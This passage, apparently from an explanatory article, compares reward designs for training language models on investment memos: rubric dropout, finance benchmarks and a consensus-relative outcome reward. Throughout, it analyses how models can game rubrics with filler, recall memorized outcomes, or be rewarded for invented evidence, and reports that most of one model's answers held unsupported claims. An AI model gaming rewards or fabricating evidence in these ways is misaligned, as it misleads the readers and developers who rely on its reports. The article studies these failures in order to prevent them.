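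Neither study tested investment judgment. Unlike an ImpossibleRubrics task, an investment forecast also has to go beyond the documents. A certificate for Larkmoor could forbid invented renewal figures, but it couldn't forbid a forecast of $460m just because that figure isn't in any document.

### Leaving criteria out at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) leave the rubric unchanged but ignore a random share of its criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three. They score all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so the scores are comparable. Because the selection changes at each step, a trick that satisfies one criterion earns points only some of the time.

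They trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the model's answers to questions from separate benchmarks. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score peaked around step 240 and then fell when graded by Claude, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising. The table shows Claude's scores as percentages.

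| Share of criteria dropped | Medicine, best | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline. The best scores were similar with and without it, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would gain little from it. Finding the peak requires regular grading by a strong judge, which cost about 20 times as much per token as the weak one.

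The science results are fairly convincing, because dropout improved the later scores in all six comparisons across three model sizes. The medical results are less convincing. The largest medical gain, from 23.2 to 26.2, came from the 4-billion-parameter model with half the criteria dropped, but a second run with the same settings scored 23.1. Nearly every other setting had only one run.

Rubrics often contain several versions of the same criterion, and a model can still earn points from one version when another is missing. Dropping similar criteria together improved the later scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, but for the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine, whether the score rose or fell depends on which two runs are compared. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated a model's answers did worse than changing nothing, and gave the 8-billion-parameter model a medical score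 of 27.0.

Dropout wouldn't help with the Larkmoor rubric. Memo A meets every criterion, so it gets full marks whichever criteria are selected. Random selection makes it harder to exploit a few criteria, but it can't add the missing criterion about whether the memo contains anything new to readers. Yang and colleagues didn't test the method on finance.

### Grading the steps of an analysis

A benchmark can grade the work behind a report instead of what the report mentions. The 928 questions in *BigFinanceBench* come with 15,656 criteria for choosing a source, finding a figure, adjusting it and calculating the result. Two LLM judges check the model's searches and calculations as well as its answer.

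Filler earns almost nothing on such a rubric. One question is whether the adjusted operating profit of the software company Dayforce is overstated if the cost of developing software counts as a real expense. A system has to find the reported $410.5m and subtract $90.1m for software development to reach $320.4m. The best of ten systems earned 58.8% of the points, and none got more than 45% of the final answers right.

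These questions can look like forecasts without requiring any judgment about the future. In one, the model has to calculate how much the recurring revenue of Udemy's business division will grow in a year, assuming that the division retains revenue from all its existing customers at the current rate for large ones and that new customers add $25m. The model has to find that rate, which is 97%. Starting from $527.2m, recurring revenue would reach 527.2 × 0.97 + 25 = $536.4m, which is growth of 1.74%. That answer earns full marks whatever Udemy later reports. An analyst would contribute a judgment about whether retention will really reach 97%, but the model is told to assume that it will.

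The rules for writing criteria would also exclude Memo B's main finding. They allow a step only if at least 95 of 100 experts would agree that it belongs in a perfect answer, and a check of procurement records that only one analyst thought of doesn't meet that standard. The benchmark therefore rewards correct work. It can still be useful in training, because a thesis built on wrong arithmetic is of little use.

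### Comparing a model with expert analysts

In *Hedge-Bench*, Cho, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing investment judgment. They recorded phone calls in which pairs of hedge fund analysts discussed a company they both knew, and turned the analysts' reasoning into 102 tasks. Each task has three or four themes, and each theme has several points that an answer should make. To get a perfect 4, an answer must cover every theme and reconcile conflicting evidence. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored a 4 in under 16% of attempts.

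The grading handles false evidence well. The model must cite a file for each claim, and an LLM judge first looks for claims that the cited files don't support. A good point that is based on an invented figure earns nothing, but the rest of the answer keeps its credit. This mattered because 89% of Sonnet's answers contained at least one unsupported claim.

A vague reference to a theme doesn't count, so a generic list of risks should score poorly. Risk was the models' weakest category, averaging 1.23 out of 4, compared with 1.61 for valuation. Cho and colleagues attribute the gap to the lack of concrete figures in questions about risk.

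But a model gets no points for insights beyond those of the two analysts. In a task on the satellite company Iridium, the rubric required answers to mention that Iridium's radio frequencies work well in bad weather. A Claude Opus model also argued that this property explains Iridium's exclusive rights to the frequencies, which protect it from competitors for 10 to 15 years. Independent evaluators considered some insights of this kind new and worth pursuing, but training on the rubric would not reward a model for finding them.

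The rubric points must also be derivable from the supplied documents, such as company filings and earnings calls, which many investors have read. A good analyst can still combine public facts in a new way, but Cho and colleagues don't check whether the result improved on consensus or came true. Outside reviewers of the tasks found that analysts mostly agreed on which questions mattered and disagreed on the answers. A rubric built from analysts' judgments can therefore teach a model which questions to ask, but it gives much weaker guidance on what to forecast.

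The rubrics may not reflect the calls. A language model wrote each rubric in a single pass, and the checks focused on whether the documents supported a point rather than whether an analyst had made it.

### Rewarding improvement on consensus

The most direct remedy is to reward the forecast once the result is known. With *c* as consensus, *F* as the memo's forecast and *Y* as the outcome, the reward is the squared error of consensus minus the squared error of the forecast:

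$$U = (Y - c)^2 - (Y - F)^2$$

If *S* = *Y* − *c* is the surprise and *D* = *F* − *c* is the memo's departure from consensus, this becomes

$$U = 2SD - D^2$$

The first term is positive when the memo departs in the same direction as the surprise. The second is a charge for departing at all, and it grows with the square of the departure. Here are the expected rewards for four writers in the Larkmoor example, in millions of dollars squared:

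| Writer | Departure from consensus | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always repeats consensus | $0 | 0 |
| Adds or subtracts $40m at random | $40m either way | −1,600 |
| Memo B's writer, as she writes now | $40m either way | 0 |
| Memo B's writer, after halving her departures | $20m either way | +400 |

Agreement earns exactly zero, and disagreement for show loses on average. Informed disagreement gains only if it is the right size. Memo B's writer departs by $40m when her evidence supports $20m, and this exaggeration reduces her expected reward to zero. If she instead forecasts $480m, in line with the −$20m surprise she expects, her expected reward is 400, which equals her added information and is the highest expected reward any forecast could earn her.

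Giving one point for beating consensus and none for losing to it would ruin these incentives, so the reward has to penalize losses too. Otherwise, a writer who randomly added $1m to the consensus forecast or subtracted $1m from it would be closer to the actual figure than consensus almost half the time, and would score far better than a writer who honestly agreed with consensus.

Subtracting the error of consensus makes no difference by itself in GRPO. All the memos in a group are about the same company, so the first term of *U* is the same for each and cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average. The consensus term helps in comparing results across companies, and it gives zero a clear meaning when a developer combines the outcome with a rubric.

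### Noise, delay and luck

If errors follow a bell curve, even the fourth writer in the table would get a negative reward for about 39% of companies. Her average reward is 400, but the standard deviation of a single reward is about 1,390, so she would need 48 independent forecasts to put her average reward two standard errors above zero. That assumes her evidence explains a quarter of the variance in surprises. If it explained 1%, she would need about 1,600 forecasts.

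Luck also affects each training step. If Larkmoor reports $530m because of one unexpected contract, GRPO reinforces whichever memo had the highest forecast below that figure, even if its reasoning was poor. Over thousands of companies, most of these mistakes should cancel out, except when the wider economy pushes many results in the same direction.

Waiting a year for each batch of results is impractical for most developers. They could train on old forecasts instead, but the model may have memorized the outcomes. An outcome reward would then reinforce recalling the answer and writing a thesis to fit it. Even without that problem, *U* depends only on the number, so a model could attach $480m to Memo A's text and get the same reward as one that had found the renewal records. Something like this may have happened when Sun and colleagues trained a model on stock returns alone and its reasoning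 score fell by half.

### Combining a rubric with outcomes

A hybrid reward can grade the evidence with the rubric and the forecast against the actual outcome. The simplest hybrid adds the two scores, but a model can then earn the guaranteed rubric points and ignore the uncertain reward for an accurate forecast, a weakness Trading-R1 shares.

A better design makes sound evidence a condition:

$$R = \begin{cases} U/\sigma^2 & \text{if the evidence passes} \\ -K & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

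Here *σ*² is the usual squared error of consensus for that company, so a large company doesn't count for more than a small one. For Larkmoor, *σ*² is 1,600, which gives the improved version of Memo B an average reward of 0.25. *K* is a fixed penalty, larger than almost any loss from a bad forecast.

The penalty is needed because *U* can be negative. CARE multiplies the reward by zero when an answer breaks a rule, which works because its rewards are never below zero. If a developer used that method here and three honest memos each scored −0.5 on a surprising result, a fourth memo with invented evidence would get zero, the best score in the group. Training would then reinforce inventing evidence.

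The evidence check can use methods from the finance benchmarks. Hedge-Bench has a judge compare each claim with its cited source, and BigFinanceBench has a judge verify each step of a calculation. For Memo B, the judge would confirm that 60 of the 90 colleges renewed and that a third of $120m is $40m. It would give no points for covering topics, so Memo A's list of risks would earn none. A memo that only agreed with consensus and cited its source would rightly pass the evidence check and still score zero.

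The check still wouldn't show that the forecast follows from the evidence. A true but irrelevant fact, such as the opening date of an office, would pass, and the forecast it accompanies could be right by luck. Changing a key fact and seeing whether the forecast changes would catch some of these cases. The judge would also be under the same pressure as any other judge used in training, and a weak one would probably start to accept evidence that doesn't support the claim.

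A developer can also use outcomes to set the rubric's weights. They could collect old memos, calculate *U* for each, and learn which features went with higher values, much as Karvetski and colleagues did with political forecasts. The resulting rubric would give a score immediately. But the weights would be based on memos written before anyone was trying to score well on the rubric, so the developer would have to refit them as the model changed.

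No published system seems to have trained on a consensus-relative reward with a check on the evidence, so the size of any benefit is unknown. An easier first step is to use outcomes to choose between rubrics. With several hundred dated memos, a developer could test whether the memos each rubric scores highly also have a higher *U*, and avoid training on any rubric that fails this test.
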